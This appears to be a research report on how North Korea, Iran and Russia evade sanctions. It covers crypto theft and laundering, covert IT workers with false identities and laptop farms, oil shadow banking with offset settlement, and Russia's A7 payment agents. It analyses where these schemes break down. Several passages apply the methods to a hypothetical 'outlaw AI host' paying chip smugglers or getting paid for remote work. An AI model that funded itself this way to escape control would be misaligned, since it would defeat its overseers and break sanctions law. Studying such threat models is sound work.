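Fees for swapping coins are small. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million from the Binance loot, less than 0.2% of the $600 million that went through it. Brokers and launderers probably take far more, because they risk losing the coins or being arrested.

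Waiting is also risky, because most of the unfrozen loot is in coins whose prices fluctuate. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) valued mixed bitcoin at about $64,500 each in November, and the site's price ticker has since shown $58,410, about 9% less. The price could just as easily have risen, but a government that needs to pay for fuel or machine parts this year can't count on that.

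### The yearly totals

The MSMT attributes 31 thefts in 2024 to North Korea, worth at least $1.19 billion, about 50% more than in 2023. It lists nine thefts worth $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department said in January 2026 that North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the MSMT's report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

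| Period | Amount stolen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $0.8bn | Implied by the MSMT's comparison with 2024 |
| 2024 | At least $1.19bn | MSMT, 31 thefts |
| January–September 2025 | At least $1.65bn | MSMT, nine thefts |
| All of 2025 | More than $2bn | US State Department, via Global Sanctions |
| 2026, to early November | About $7bn | Binance, Bitget and KelpDAO thefts only |
| 2021–2026 | More than $13bn | Chainalysis, via Greig |

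Published totals differ partly because analysts require different amounts of evidence before they blame North Korea. The MSMT counts only thefts that its members can attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its figures are minimums. TRM Labs attributed 76% of this year's losses from crypto hacks to North Korea, while Chainalysis attributed almost 90%. The gap could come from different attributions, lists of hacks or cut-off dates.

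Estimates also depend on when the coins are valued, because prices change by the minute. The MSMT's own report puts the Bybit theft at $1.4 billion, $1.46 billion and nearly $1.5 billion in different places. Estimates for Binance range from $6.3 billion to $6.4 billion. All these figures value the coins at about the time of the theft and don't subtract any that were later frozen or returned.

Chainalysis and the security firm Mandiant helped the MSMT compile its list, so Chainalysis's total is not an independent check on the MSMT's, even when the two are close.

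The income is very uneven. The Bybit theft alone accounts for 89% of the MSMT's total for the first nine months of 2025, and three thefts make up 70% of the 2024 total. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before the one that succeeded. A state that lived on such thefts would struggle to plan its purchases, because one or two successes largely determine its income for the year.

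### What the money means to North Korea

The Binance theft was worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated GDP, AsiaOne reported. Foreign-currency revenue is a more useful comparison, because foreign sellers want foreign currency and much of GDP is produced and used at home. Thefts brought in about a third of that revenue in 2024, by the MSMT's estimate, which implies total foreign-currency revenue of around $3.6 billion. The true share was probably somewhat smaller, because the estimate values the coins at the time of the theft and ignores losses in laundering.

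By that measure, the unfrozen part of the Binance loot is nearly as large as everything North Korea earned abroad in 2024. If the country kept only half, it would still have about $1.7 billion, more than the face value of all the thefts the MSMT lists for 2024. Redbord likewise says the hackers can lose most of what they steal and still do very well.

Theft has also helped North Korea recover income it lost to sanctions. The UN imposed its toughest sanctions in 2016 and 2017, and the MSMT thinks North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than it did before they took effect. Weapons sales to Russia were the other main reason.

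Less is known about how North Korea spends the money. US officials claimed in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of its ballistic missile programme, according to White. This claim is hard to check because North Korea publishes no usable accounts and stolen money spent on food can free other money for missiles. The evidence for particular purchases is better. The MSMT found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions.

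Deals like these need no broker, so the buyer avoids the broker's fee and the wait for cash. They work only with sellers who accept stablecoins, and Tether or Circle could freeze a seller's payment if investigators traced it in time. An outlaw AI host could pay chip smugglers the same way if the smugglers accepted stablecoins.

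## How North Korea earns wages through covert remote workers

North Korea also earns foreign money by getting its programmers hired at foreign companies under false names. A company thinks it is paying a freelancer in Ukraine or an employee in New Jersey, but most of the wage goes to the North Korean state. The MSMT estimated in October 2025 that these IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Cryptocurrency theft brought in more that year, but it depends on a few big successes, while wages come in every month.

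### From a false name to a payment

North Korea's remote IT workers usually live abroad in small teams, mostly in China. One team of 15 lives in the dormitory of a clothing factory in the Dandong area, near the North Korean border, and builds gambling websites. Each team has a manager who sets its targets and finds the false papers and payment accounts it needs.

Workers invent some identities, steal others and rent the rest from willing people. A standard package from brokers in Ukraine costs $120 to $160 and includes identity-verified accounts on freelance job sites, LinkedIn and payment services. The MSMT thinks Ukrainian names are popular partly because Western companies want to help Ukrainians.

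A freelancer may need only these accounts, but a salaried employee usually gets a company laptop, which the employer posts to a home address. A facilitator in the employer's country receives the laptop, keeps it online and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be in that country. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. Some facilitators also attend job interviews or meet employers in person, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a warning from 11 governments.

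The employer pays into an account that belongs to the facilitator, a shell company or the person whose identity the worker is using. The account holder keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. Investigators know less about this stage than about the false identities. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the MSMT's information on how workers receive, move and pool their money scattered.

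Each worker has to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and the best can earn up to $100,000. About half usually goes to the organisation that sent the worker, and the government, partners and superiors take further cuts. Some workers keep as little as 5% of their earnings.

The organisations that send the workers include companies under the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry, military intelligence and the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees weapons production. One of the department's companies, Ryugyong, had IT workers employed at more than eight foreign companies in 2025. It also tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones, and the MSMT thinks the wages probably paid for some of its purchases. The security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence organisation, between December 2025 and February 2026,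 according to SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026).

### The Wang case

In April 2026 a US federal court sentenced two New Jersey men who had pleaded guilty, Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that operated from about 2021 to October 2024. The network used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get workers hired at more than 100 US companies, including many in the Fortune 500.

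Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He supervised at least five facilitators in the United States, who together kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes. He and one of these facilitators, Zhenxing Wang, also set up shell companies, with no staff or real business, so that the workers seemed to come from legitimate American firms. Employers paid millions of dollars into these companies' accounts, and much of it went abroad.

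The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One participant abroad also copied export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

The Wangs and four other facilitators received nearly $700,000, equal to about 14% of what North Korea earned. Other facilitators have worked for far less. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who pleaded guilty in another case, charged $176,850, according to Fortune (2025). Her fee was about 1% of the more than $17 million her scheme generated. North Korea could pay most facilitators several times more and still profit.

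Investigators stopped the Wangs' network but recovered little of North Korea's share. The 29 financial accounts they seized held only tens of thousands of dollars, and eight other defendants were still at large when the court sentenced the two men.

### IT workers and other labourers

North Korea also sends people abroad to work on building sites and in factories, fisheries and restaurants. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates the number and earnings of all overseas labourers together.

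| | IT workers | All overseas labourers |
|---|---|---|
| Number abroad | 1,000–2,000 | 35,600–101,280 |
| In China | 1,000–1,500 | 20,000–70,000 |
| In Russia | 150–300 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Yearly income for North Korea | $350m–800m (2024) | $450m–800m (2025) |
| Typical earnings per worker | $10,000 a month | $7,500 a year, in Russia |
| Share the worker keeps | As little as 5–10% | 10–20% |

The two income figures overlap, so adding them together would count the earnings of IT workers abroad twice. The labour total includes these workers, since *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year* (Jung, 2026) lists information technology among the sectors covered. The IT figure also includes another 450 to 1,200 people who do the same work from inside North Korea.

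The estimates of how many IT workers there are and how much they earn are hard to reconcile. The headcounts add up to 1,450 to 3,200 people, including those in North Korea. At $10,000 a month each, they would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, and even the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of the estimated income range. To earn $800 million, 3,200 workers would need to average more than $20,000 a month each. There may be more workers than the MSMT counted, since it calls its headcount conservative and the UN Panel of Experts estimated 3,000 to 10,000 abroad in 2023. If the headcount is right, the true income is probably near the bottom of the range.

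Ordinary labourers earn much less and work in harsh conditions. Builders in three Russian cities earn around $800 a month before compulsory payments to the state and work 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Al Jazeera's *North Korea's Forced Labour Reaches Europe* (2026), which draws on Global Rights Compliance's interviews with 21 workers. Other labourers assemble drones. The MSMT puts their number as high as 25,000, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026). That would be most of the North Koreans working in Russia.

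Russian companies hire these labourers knowingly, so the labourers don't need to fool them. Pyongyang Rungra Construction Company, for example, has an arrangement to supply workers to the Russian firm Modul-T. The Russian government disguises many labourers as students by giving them student visas.

Russian companies also hire some North Korean programmers openly, but pay them far less than the Western wages that covert workers can get by using false identities. A front company for the defence ministry agreed to send 25 IT workers to a firm in Vladivostok for an average salary of at least $1,200 a month, about an eighth of the usual monthly target.

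On 21 September 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry called the MSMT's new report fabricated and described the country's labour ties as routine and lawful. Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* that the ministry also called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group". The ministry added that no new sanctions would block the country's development, according to Reuters' *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026).

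The MSMT's members are not neutral, and they acknowledge in their report that they could not independently verify every media account they used. But the claim that the work is lawful is weak. The UN's 2019 deadline for sending North Korean workers home binds every member state, even if the host government is willing to let them stay. Programmers also wouldn't need stolen American names for routine economic cooperation.

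### How workers use AI

Most of the published evidence is about workers using AI to get hired. In a campaign researchers call Wagemole, North Koreans used tools such as ChatGPT to create fake identities and apply for remote jobs. Files they accidentally exposed online included résumés, scripts for introducing themselves and model answers to common interview questions. Workers also generate profile photos and large numbers of cover letters, and use deepfake video and audio in interviews, according to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

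There is less evidence about AI's role in the job itself. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users had debugged code with its tools and researched hacking software and cryptocurrency. Some of them belonged to a hacking group, so this may be weak evidence about ordinary IT workers, although debugging is also a large part of a programmer's paid work. A ban by one AI company would not necessarily stop North Korean users from using AI. According to the MSMT, the TraderTraitor hackers, who robbed Bybit, have had accounts with both ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek.

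AI probably lets each worker manage more identities. In late 2024 one worker was using at least 12, some of them as references for others. However, the MSMT thinks the IT workers' total income fell modestly in 2024, when AI tools were already widely available. AI may still have helped, since American investigators were shutting down parts of the scheme at the same time.

Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, where a model helps with particular tasks, from AI-enabled evasion, where it runs the whole scheme. The IT worker cases described here are AI-assisted, because people still have to receive the laptops and open the bank accounts.

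AI has made workers harder to detect from their writing. The FBI alert still lists clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but warns that workers can now use language models to write convincingly. The other signs it lists include a payment account in a different name, several accounts opened with the same identity document, and implausibly long working hours. Better AI won't remove these signs, because they come from teams of people sharing borrowed accounts.

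### Where the scheme breaks

Identity checks are the easiest obstacle to get around, because a worker who loses a false account can buy another package for about $150. Interviewing people in person, as the alert recommends, is more effective, but workers can hire stand-ins. In-person interviews still make each job more expensive and riskier to get, because a stand-in must be paid and might talk to the police.

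The laptop is a more serious weakness. Someone has to receive it at a real address in a country where police can arrest them, and one facilitator may serve many workers. Oleksandr Didenko, a facilitator based in Ukraine, had supported at least 300 North Korean IT workers before his arrest in Poland in 2024, according to the MSMT. That is equivalent to 10–20% of the MSMT's estimate of the whole workforce. His arrest caused widespread disruption, and workers lost jobs at two or more US companies because they could no longer use his laptop farms.

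US authorities have since put more pressure on facilitators. They searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, according to HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*. Between January and late July 2026, courts sent eight people to prison for taking part in such schemes, according to FBI figures cited by the security company Pindrop. But new facilitators are easy to find. In Ukraine, self-described business trainers advertise laptop hosting on social media as passive income, and some of their channels have thousands of followers.

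Banks and payment companies can delay or block workers' pay after the work is done, and Western payment platforms have done so by closing accounts. Payoneer, for example, closed more than 20 accounts that a facilitator in Argentina had maintained for two workers. Workers increasingly want cryptocurrency instead, but asking an employer for it is one of the alert's warning signs. An AI system that earned money by remote work would have the same problem getting paid.

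The teams abroad also depend on governments that tolerate them, above all China's. In 2024 an MSMT member gave China details of four IT teams, and China has not indicated that it acted. Chinese authorities have been stricter when their own secrets were at risk. In April 2025 they reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker on suspicion of stealing military secrets. Surveillance of the workers increased, and by July new teams had trouble entering the country (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). One North Korean company responded by leasing a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, where its workers could use the Chinese internet without entering China. Other companies tried to get programmers into China as garment workers.

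Russia is more welcoming. The MSMT thought Russia might receive 350 to 1,800 North Korean IT workers in 2025, several times the number already there. The United States can't arrest people who stay in Russia or China, but it can sanction them. In October 2026 it sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over the IT worker scheme (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

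North Korea is expanding its facilities for IT workers at home, which reduces its need for host countries but leaves other weaknesses. Workers inside the country rely more heavily on foreign facilitators to get jobs and send back the money. They also need internet connections through China and Russia, and companies from both countries have been helping North Korea increase its bandwidth.

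## How Iran is paid for its oil

Oil is one of Iran's main sources of foreign currency, and before the war that began in February 2026, most of its oil exports went to China. Unlike North Korea, which has to steal or deceive to earn foreign money, Iran has a product that buyers want. But it has trouble collecting payment because US sanctions have cut its banks off from the international financial system. Iran instead moves its money abroad through a network of front companies, banks and money changers that the US Treasury calls "shadow banking".

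### From the terminal to the refinery

The cargo in this account is a composite of published cases from before the war. A tanker from Iran's shadow fleet of hundreds of vessels loads crude oil at an Iranian terminal. On the way to Asia it pumps the oil into a second tanker with no open connection to Iran. Ships used by Max Maritime Solutions, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), made several such transfers and took the oil on to Chinese refineries, according to *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. One of these ships flew Panama's flag and belonged to a Hong Kong company.

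Traders may also blend the oil with oil from other countries and forge papers for the mixture. They most often label it "Malaysian blend", according to Baker McKenzie's *FinCEN issues alert on IRGC money laundering through front companies*. The usual buyer is a "teapot", one of China's small independent refineries. A teapot probably has little American business to lose, but buying is still risky and few others bid, so Iran has to sell at a discount.

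### Who collects the money

The refinery pays an Iranian front company instead of an Iranian bank. Between March 2020 and January 2023, for example, the small independent refinery Shandong Shengxing Chemical sent more than $800 million to one called China Oil and Petroleum.

Two kinds of middleman connect the front companies to Iran's banks. An exchange house is a licensed money changer that also makes foreign payments for its customers. A "rahbar" company is a private firm, affiliated with one bank, that manages shell companies abroad for that bank. Iran's rahbars manage thousands of these shell companies, according to the US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran Shadow Banking Facilitators*, an announcement of sanctions in April 2026. The Treasury believes that Iran's central bank oversees the whole system, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking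 networks* (2026).

Shahr Bank's rahbar works through a front company called HMS Trading, which arranges finance, guarantees and payments for oil shipments. HMS in turn uses smaller front companies, including Shuqun Ltd in Britain. Through 2024, Shuqun transferred more than $70 million in oil payments on behalf of the National Iranian Oil Company. Shuqun's owner, who has two other British front companies, is a Filipino national, so a bank that checked the ownership would have seen no Iranian name.

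### Settlement by offset

Once the front company has the money, Iran's oil exporter still needs rials to pay its bills at home. Iranian importers have the opposite need, since they earn rials but owe their suppliers foreign currency. An exchange house can serve both by offsetting one debt against the other.

In the following example, with invented numbers, an exporter has sold a $10 million cargo to a Chinese refinery, and an importer owes a foreign supplier $10 million for machinery. The exchange house controls a front company in Dubai, and a dollar is worth one million rials.

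| Step | Front company's account in Dubai | Exchange house's account in Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| The refinery pays for the oil | +$10m | |
| The importer pays the exchange house | | +10tn rials |
| The front company pays the machinery supplier | −$10m | |
| The exchange house pays the oil exporter | | −10tn rials |
| Balance | $0 | 0 rials |

No money crossed Iran's border, because the refinery's dollars went to the supplier and the importer's rials went to the exporter. In effect, Iran swapped oil for machinery. The exchange house would also charge a fee, and it could offset its debts to other exchange houses against what they owe it, so that only the difference would need a bank transfer.

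The accounts balance because the importer needed exactly the amount the refinery had paid. If the machinery had cost $6 million, the other $4 million would have stayed in Dubai until another importer needed it. An outlaw AI host could use offset too, but only if it sold something abroad or had another source of foreign money, because every import spends money held abroad.

Such a balance is hard to spend in other countries. The supplier's bank has to accept money from a company with no obvious business, and banks in Europe or Japan are more likely to ask questions than the bank that opened the account. A dollar payment usually goes through a correspondent account at an American bank, which can block or report it. Paying in yuan avoids the American bank, but yuan are useful mainly for buying Chinese goods. Iran therefore has a strong reason to import from the places where its oil money is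 held, even if the goods there are worse or more expensive.

### What American banks reported

FinCEN's October 2025 analysis is the most detailed public account of these payments. FinCEN started with the reports American banks must file on suspicious transactions, using those on transactions made in 2024, and other bank data on payments from certain foreign institutions. It kept payments of at least $500,000 whose link to Iran it could corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, or $4.4 million on average. Only 166 companies linked to Iran accounted for 95% of the activity.

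Companies in the UAE, nearly all in Dubai, sent or received 71% of the money, compared with 53% for companies in Hong Kong and 24% for those in Singapore. These shares add up to more than 100% because a payment can involve two places. Shell companies in Hong Kong sent the most, usually from accounts at mainland Chinese banks, and shell companies in the UAE received the most.

The analysis also shows that some of the money paid for imports. Companies that FinCEN suspects of buying export-controlled technology for Iran handled about $413 million, 5% of the total. Most of it came from shell companies in Hong Kong, and the buyers spent almost all of it at electronics and technology firms. Companies in Oman received 44% of this money, more than those in Hong Kong and mainland China combined.

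The $9 billion covers only payments that went through an American bank and that banks noticed, which excludes most payments in yuan, so it is not an estimate of Iran's oil income. It also counts some money more than once, since the same dollar can go from an oil company to a shell company in Hong Kong and then to another in Dubai. Some of the payments may have been innocent, and FinCEN describes the links to Iran only as potential.

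Iran's networks were still using the dollar system. All $9 billion went through correspondent accounts at banks in the United States, and Washington pressures foreign banks by threatening their access to such accounts.

In November 2026 FinCEN reported another $14.7 billion in potential Iranian shadow banking from January 2025 to August 2026 (summarised in Newsroom America, *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking*, 2026). That is about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024, although the US had greatly expanded its sanctions in the meantime. This is weak evidence that the sanctions failed, because FinCEN had issued several warnings to banks since June 2025, and banks may have been catching a larger share of a smaller trade.

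### Sanctions on exchange houses and banks

The United States began its current campaign against Iranian shadow banking on 6 June 2025. It sanctioned more than 35 people and companies, according to a State Department statement in Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iran’s “Shadow Banking” Network of Money Launderers and Illicit Oil Traders* (2025). They were part of a network centred on the Zarringhalam brothers, whose exchange houses used front companies in the UAE and Hong Kong to launder billions of dollars. On 9 July the Treasury sanctioned a similar network that moved oil money for the Qods Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to VOA.

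In January 2026 the Treasury sanctioned 18 people and entities that had laundered oil money through networks tied to Bank Melli and Shahr Bank (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It sanctioned 35 more in April, including the rahbars of Shahr Bank and six other banks. In August, in its eighth action of the year, it sanctioned Titan Exchange and Alps International, two Dubai fronts that had served Shahr Bank "for years" (The New Region, 2026). In November it sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies.

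Sanctions targeted Shahr Bank's networks three times in eight months. The bank may have replaced its fronts each time, or the Treasury may have needed that long to find them all. Either way, sanctions on one layer of the networks left others working.

Threatening a foreign bank can do more damage, because one bank may serve many fronts. On 28 August 2026, FinCEN proposed cutting off the UAE branches of Banque Misr from correspondent accounts at American banks. FinCEN had found 103 suspected Iranian front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through those branches between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. About $520 million of that moved in the last 12 months of that period, roughly 40% below the yearly rate of the previous 18 months. The flow had fallen well before the proposal, perhaps because of earlier sanctions, the war or a move to other banks.

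Some governments have responded to this pressure. Türkiye took control of Golden Global Investment Bank after the United States sanctioned it, and revoked the licence of Iran's Bank Mellat, according to the Treasury's account in EconoTimes' *US Treasury says Iran has stopped loading oil since August*. Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's licence, and the UAE restricted Bank Melli's branches. The law firm Ballard Spahr reported that the US also acted against A7, a payment network better known for serving Russia, on 1 October as part of the same campaign.

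### Stablecoins and crypto exchanges

Stablecoins let Iranian businesses hold dollars without a foreign bank account. An importer can buy tokens with rials on a crypto exchange in Iran and send them to a supplier abroad, if the supplier accepts them. The crypto exchange then does much the same job as an exchange house. The US Treasury has sanctioned digital-asset exchanges as part of its campaign against shadow banking.

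The weakness of these tokens is that their issuers can freeze them. EconoTimes reported that in December 2026 the Treasury claimed to have helped freeze several hundred million dollars' worth of crypto that it ties to the Iranian state. Even $900 million would be only 6% of the bank payments in FinCEN's update. But a freeze can still hurt Iran more than reports of a larger sum in suspicious transfers, because Iran can't use frozen coins, while many of the payments that banks reported had probably already reached the recipient.

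### How much of the price is lost

FinCEN recorded payments, not prices per barrel, so its data can't show the size of the discount, but they give a rough idea of shipping costs. Oil companies with suspected links to Iran sent about $2.6 billion in 2024, and 18% of it went to shipping companies. That share is uncertain because the data miss many oil payments and count others twice. Any oil exporter may have to pay for shipping, so only part of the 18% is a cost of sanctions.

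Theft is harder to measure. The money sits in accounts that legally belong to someone else, and the Iranian state can hardly sue in a foreign court to recover it. Iranian whistleblowers have described officials embezzling billions of dollars through the network, according to a Treasury statement that FinCEN quotes. In August 2026 the Treasury claimed that Iran was losing "substantial sums to corruption and mismanagement". The Treasury has an interest in making the system look corrupt, but the arrangement does give people a reason to steal.

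A rough calculation shows how these losses combine. If oil worth $100 on the open market sells at a $10 discount, and extra shipping costs $5 and fees $2, Iran has $83 in a foreign account. If a tenth of that is stolen or stuck, it can spend about $75. Doubling every loss leaves about $53. These inputs are assumptions, but they suggest that Iran loses between a quarter and a half of the market price. Exporting would still make sense at $53 if the oil cost less than that to produce.

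### UN sanctions, war and the blockade

UN sanctions returned in September 2025 with little visible effect on this system. FinCEN found that the networks' methods stayed much the same through 2026. China does not accept that the UN sanctions returned, and the refiners, traders and banks involved already risked American sanctions.

The war had a much larger effect, because the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. By early June 2026 oil exports were down 89%, to a six-year low (Hilotin, *Iran oil exports collapse*). A preliminary deal that month briefly reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, but the deal failed and the United States restored the blockade in July. Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to ship-tracking estimates in Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026).

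Iran could keep selling oil for some time after its exports stopped, from tankers already beyond the blockade. This stock fell from about 90 million barrels to 29 million by early September, according to Ynet's *Iran’s offshore oil stockpile could run out by October* (2026). Sales from this stock explain how Iran's oil minister could say in late August that deliveries were continuing, as Press TV's *Iran confirms continued oil deliveries to customers* (2026) reported, although no crude had crossed the blockade since mid-July. By November the stock was gone, according to figures from the ship-tracking firm Kpler in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian attacks in Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman highest*.

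Some oil still gets out by other routes. Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA told Bloomberg that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day were reaching the market through Iraq. At an assumed $60 a barrel, that would be worth $360 million to $540 million a month before smugglers and middlemen took their share. Iran also sends oil across the Caspian Sea to Russia.

Smaller ships have carried more than 180 cargoes of cooking gas, refined products, bitumen and petrochemicals past the blockade. *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea*, a December article in The Jerusalem Post, cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that valued these cargoes at about $1 billion. That averages about $5.5 million a cargo, and the total is worth roughly as much as eight supertankers of crude at $60 a barrel. The US military estimates that it has prevented more than $33 billion in oil exports.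 That figure depends on what Iran would otherwise have sold, but the smaller cargoes are worth far too little to make up the difference.

More than a third of those cargoes went to the UAE, even though its government has been restricting Iranian banks. Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury official, told the *Journal* that Gulf states see no contradiction in doing both, because they are "desperate for stability".

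With less oil money abroad, exchange houses have less to offset against imports. The Treasury said the rial fell to about three million to the dollar in late November, a drop of more than 60% in under a year. War and inflation probably account for part of the fall. At that rate, the $10 million of machinery in the earlier example would cost an importer 30 trillion rials. The Treasury also said Iran was having trouble collecting money for oil it had already sold, partly because of corruption among the people trusted to sell it.

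## How Russia pays for imports outside the Western banking system

Russia can still ship and sell its exports, so it earns foreign money more easily than Iran does. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) estimates that Russia sold about $132 billion of goods to China and bought $111 billion from it in the year to April 2026. But a Russian company with plenty of money may still be unable to pay a supplier, because the supplier's bank or an intermediary bank can refuse or delay the payment.

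### Why banks in friendly countries hesitate

Western governments have cut more than 70 major Russian banks off from SWIFT since the 2022 invasion, according to OCCRP's *There Will Be No Trace*. Banks use SWIFT to send each other payment instructions. A bank without it can still pay abroad, but only if a foreign bank agrees to deal with it some other way.

Chinese banks had no legal duty to refuse Russian payments. China's exports to Russia dipped in spring 2022 and then climbed steeply. Deryugina and Shepotylo think Chinese firms waited to see how the West would respond and resumed business when it did not punish them.

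A US order of December 2023 made foreign banks more likely to be punished for handling payments for Russia's war industry. A Chinese bank can't easily tell whether a machine tool is going to a car plant or a missile plant. It earns a small fee for handling the payment but could lose its access to dollars if it misjudges where the tool is going, so it has reason to refuse or delay many more payments than the order covers.

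Trade in the most sensitive goods did fall the following year. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* reports, from customs records, that Russia's imports of industrial equipment fell from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, and attributes this partly to "Russia fatigue" among Chinese manufacturers and financiers. The order may have caused the fall, since the timing fits, but customs records don't show why a sale fell through, and Russian firms may have imported some goods without declaring them. Total trade between Russia and China has since reached new highs, so if the order reduced trade, it mainly affected goods tied to the war.

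In June 2026 the threat of US sanctions was still slowing payments between China and Russia, and Chinese banks were tightening their checks and using intermediaries, according to *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026). That month the Kremlin envoy Boris Titov said there were no longer any problems, because businesses were using "clearing platforms" that cost somewhat more than ordinary transfers (Balakirev, *Спецпредставитель президента РФ*). Both accounts could be right if direct payments are slow but most payments through intermediaries arrive. A reliable rejection rate is hard to find because banks have little reason to publish how many payments they refuse.

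### Payment agents

Payment agents pay foreign suppliers on behalf of Russian importers. The largest is A7. Promsvyazbank (PSB), a state-owned bank that mainly serves Russia's defence industry, launched A7 in October 2024 and owns 49% of it. Ilan Shor, a businessman convicted in Moldova of a billion-dollar bank fraud, owns the other 51%.

The Centre for Information Resilience's *A7 Abroad* (2025) uses A7's promotional slides to describe the process. The importer pays rubles to A7 in Russia. A7 then instructs a "sub-agent" abroad, almost certainly a shell company, which pays the supplier from its own account. The supplier's bank sees a payment from, for example, a trading company in Dubai. To make this convincing, the sub-agent has to pose as the real buyer, using false invoices and trade records.

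Many smaller agents offer similar services. Undercover reporters contacted nine of them on Telegram, and seven were eager to help (Peutherer, 2026, *‘There will be no trace’*). One was willing to arrange payment to Germany for drones. Another agent said that 90% of his customers were buying sanctioned goods such as chips and machine tools. An online reviewer had accused his firm of stealing customers' money. The agent denied it.

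In September 2025 A7 advertised a commission of 0.36% for businesses and 0.5% for individuals, and it charged exporters nothing. The real cost of using agents is probably much higher. A think tank cited by Peutherer puts the costs of trading with Russia outside SWIFT at $10 billion to $30 billion a year, with brokers' fees a sizeable part. That is about 2–5% of Russia's total goods trade, which is roughly $550 billion based on Deryugina and Shepotylo's figures. A 0.36% commission on all that trade would come to only $2 billion. Businesses may be paying the rest through poor exchange rates, higher fees at smaller agents, or charges in each country a payment passes through.

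The shell companies are the weak point, because a bank may block a payment if the company sending it has no plausible reason to buy the goods. One A7 customer, who exports cars, complained that his money had not arrived in his United Arab Emirates (UAE) account because A7 had tried to send it from a company that sells gravel. The Centre for Information Resilience identified ten companies probably linked to A7, eight of which were in the UAE or claimed to be.

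Another customer, a coffee importer, wrote on 20 September 2025 that payments through Dubai had been stuck since about the 8th. By the 26th, others said that A7 was rerouting stuck payments to China through Indonesia. These Telegram posts are unverified, but they suggest that a whole route could fail for weeks and that A7 could find another within the same month.

### Netting exports against imports

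A shell company abroad needs foreign currency to pay suppliers, and Russian exporters can provide it. As in Iran's offset system, the shell company collects what a foreign customer owes a Russian exporter and uses the money to pay for another Russian company's imports, while A7 pays the exporter in Russia. A7 has good reason to charge exporters nothing, because it needs their foreign earnings above all.

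Leaked A7 files show that oil revenue from the state company Rosneft supplied foreign currency for imports, including military and dual-use goods, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Rosneft* (2026). Trade with China suits this method well because Russia sells China $21 billion more than it buys, so export earnings already in China could in principle pay for every Chinese import.

The difficulty is matching a few big exporters with thousands of importers. A7 claims to have more than 10,000 customers and to process about 1,500 transactions a day. It also sells promissory notes, which an importer can give to an agent to settle with the foreign company. www1.ru's *Monopoly Money* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the notes have ultraviolet markings and a QR code, and can be exchanged for rubles at A7's offices.

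Netting fails if too little export money comes in or if a bank closes the shell company's account. One closure could trap an exporter's earnings and leave an importer's supplier unpaid.

### Cash from the Moscow markets

Much of the money A7 receives from importers is cash. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and the Russian outlet Proekt found from leaked records that A7 processed at least 283 tons of banknotes, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. Most of the money was bound for China, according to *Kremlin payment firm A7 has been pumping billions in 'untraceable' cash* (Rowley, 2026). *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow* (Rowley and Baghdasaryan, 2026) reports that the system developed as sanctions made Chinese banks more wary of Russian customers.

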